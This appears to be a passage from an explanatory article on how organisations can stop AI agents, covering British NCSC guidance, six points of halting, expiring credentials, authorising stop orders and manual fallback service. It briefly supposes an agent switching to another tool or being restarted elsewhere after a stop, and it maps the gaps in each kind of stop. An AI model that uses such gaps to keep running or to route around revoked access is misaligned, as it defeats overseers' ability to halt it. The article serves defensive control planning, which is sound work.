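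Britain's approach is advice that companies can adopt immediately. On August 20, 2026, the NCSC published interim guidance that it plans to replace with formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations to name who is responsible for an agent's operations, monitor risky activity in real time, and be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the servers that run its model. In guidance from May, the NCSC told organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it.

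Of the four, only the British advice currently applies directly to a company like the retailer. It also gives the most detail about what a stop must cover.

### Why one switch is not enough

Perez identifies six places to halt an agent, rather than the single one that "kill switch" suggests, and each leaves something running. If the model's developer stops the model from producing text, the harness may still carry out calls the model has already written. If the retailer cuts off one tool, the agent may find another. If it shuts down the server that runs the harness, someone or something can start the agent elsewhere. The other three places are the servers that run the model, the chips inside them and the power supply. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that would explain what happened.

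Different companies usually control these places. The retailer controls its agent's tools, a cloud company may control the server, and the developer controls the model. No law that Perez examined requires them to act together. In 2008, the companies that tried to contain the Conficker computer worm had to rely on volunteers, and one participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything. The retailer can require cooperation in its contracts and specify whom to call at night.

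Security specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* also say that stopping a model could interrupt essential services that rely on it, and that it isn't obvious whether the software's seller or the customer's head of IT should decide. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet worldwide. Developers also can't switch off copies of a model that other people run on their own machines.

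Specialists recommend many small off switches. If each agent has its own identity and permissions, a company can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. Credentials that expire after a few hours stop an agent unless something renews them, even when nobody notices a problem. Proposals for controls inside computer chips follow the same principle. These designs make stopping the default, but someone still has to decide when to renew, and automatic renewal makes running the default again.

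More switches also mean more ways to forge a stop order. Perez argues that the software should check both who sent an order and whether the sender may stop that agent. A pause that any employee can order should therefore be limited to one agent, and an order that affects all 200 should need the manager on call.

The switches can all fail, or they can work and leave the company without its agents. For these cases, Perez proposes keeping a copy of essential records that no agent can reach, and a way to provide a minimum service without AI. He would make the second a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities. For the retailer, the minimum service might be taking orders and paying staff by hand for a few days. A manager who knows the company can do that will find it easier to order a stop.
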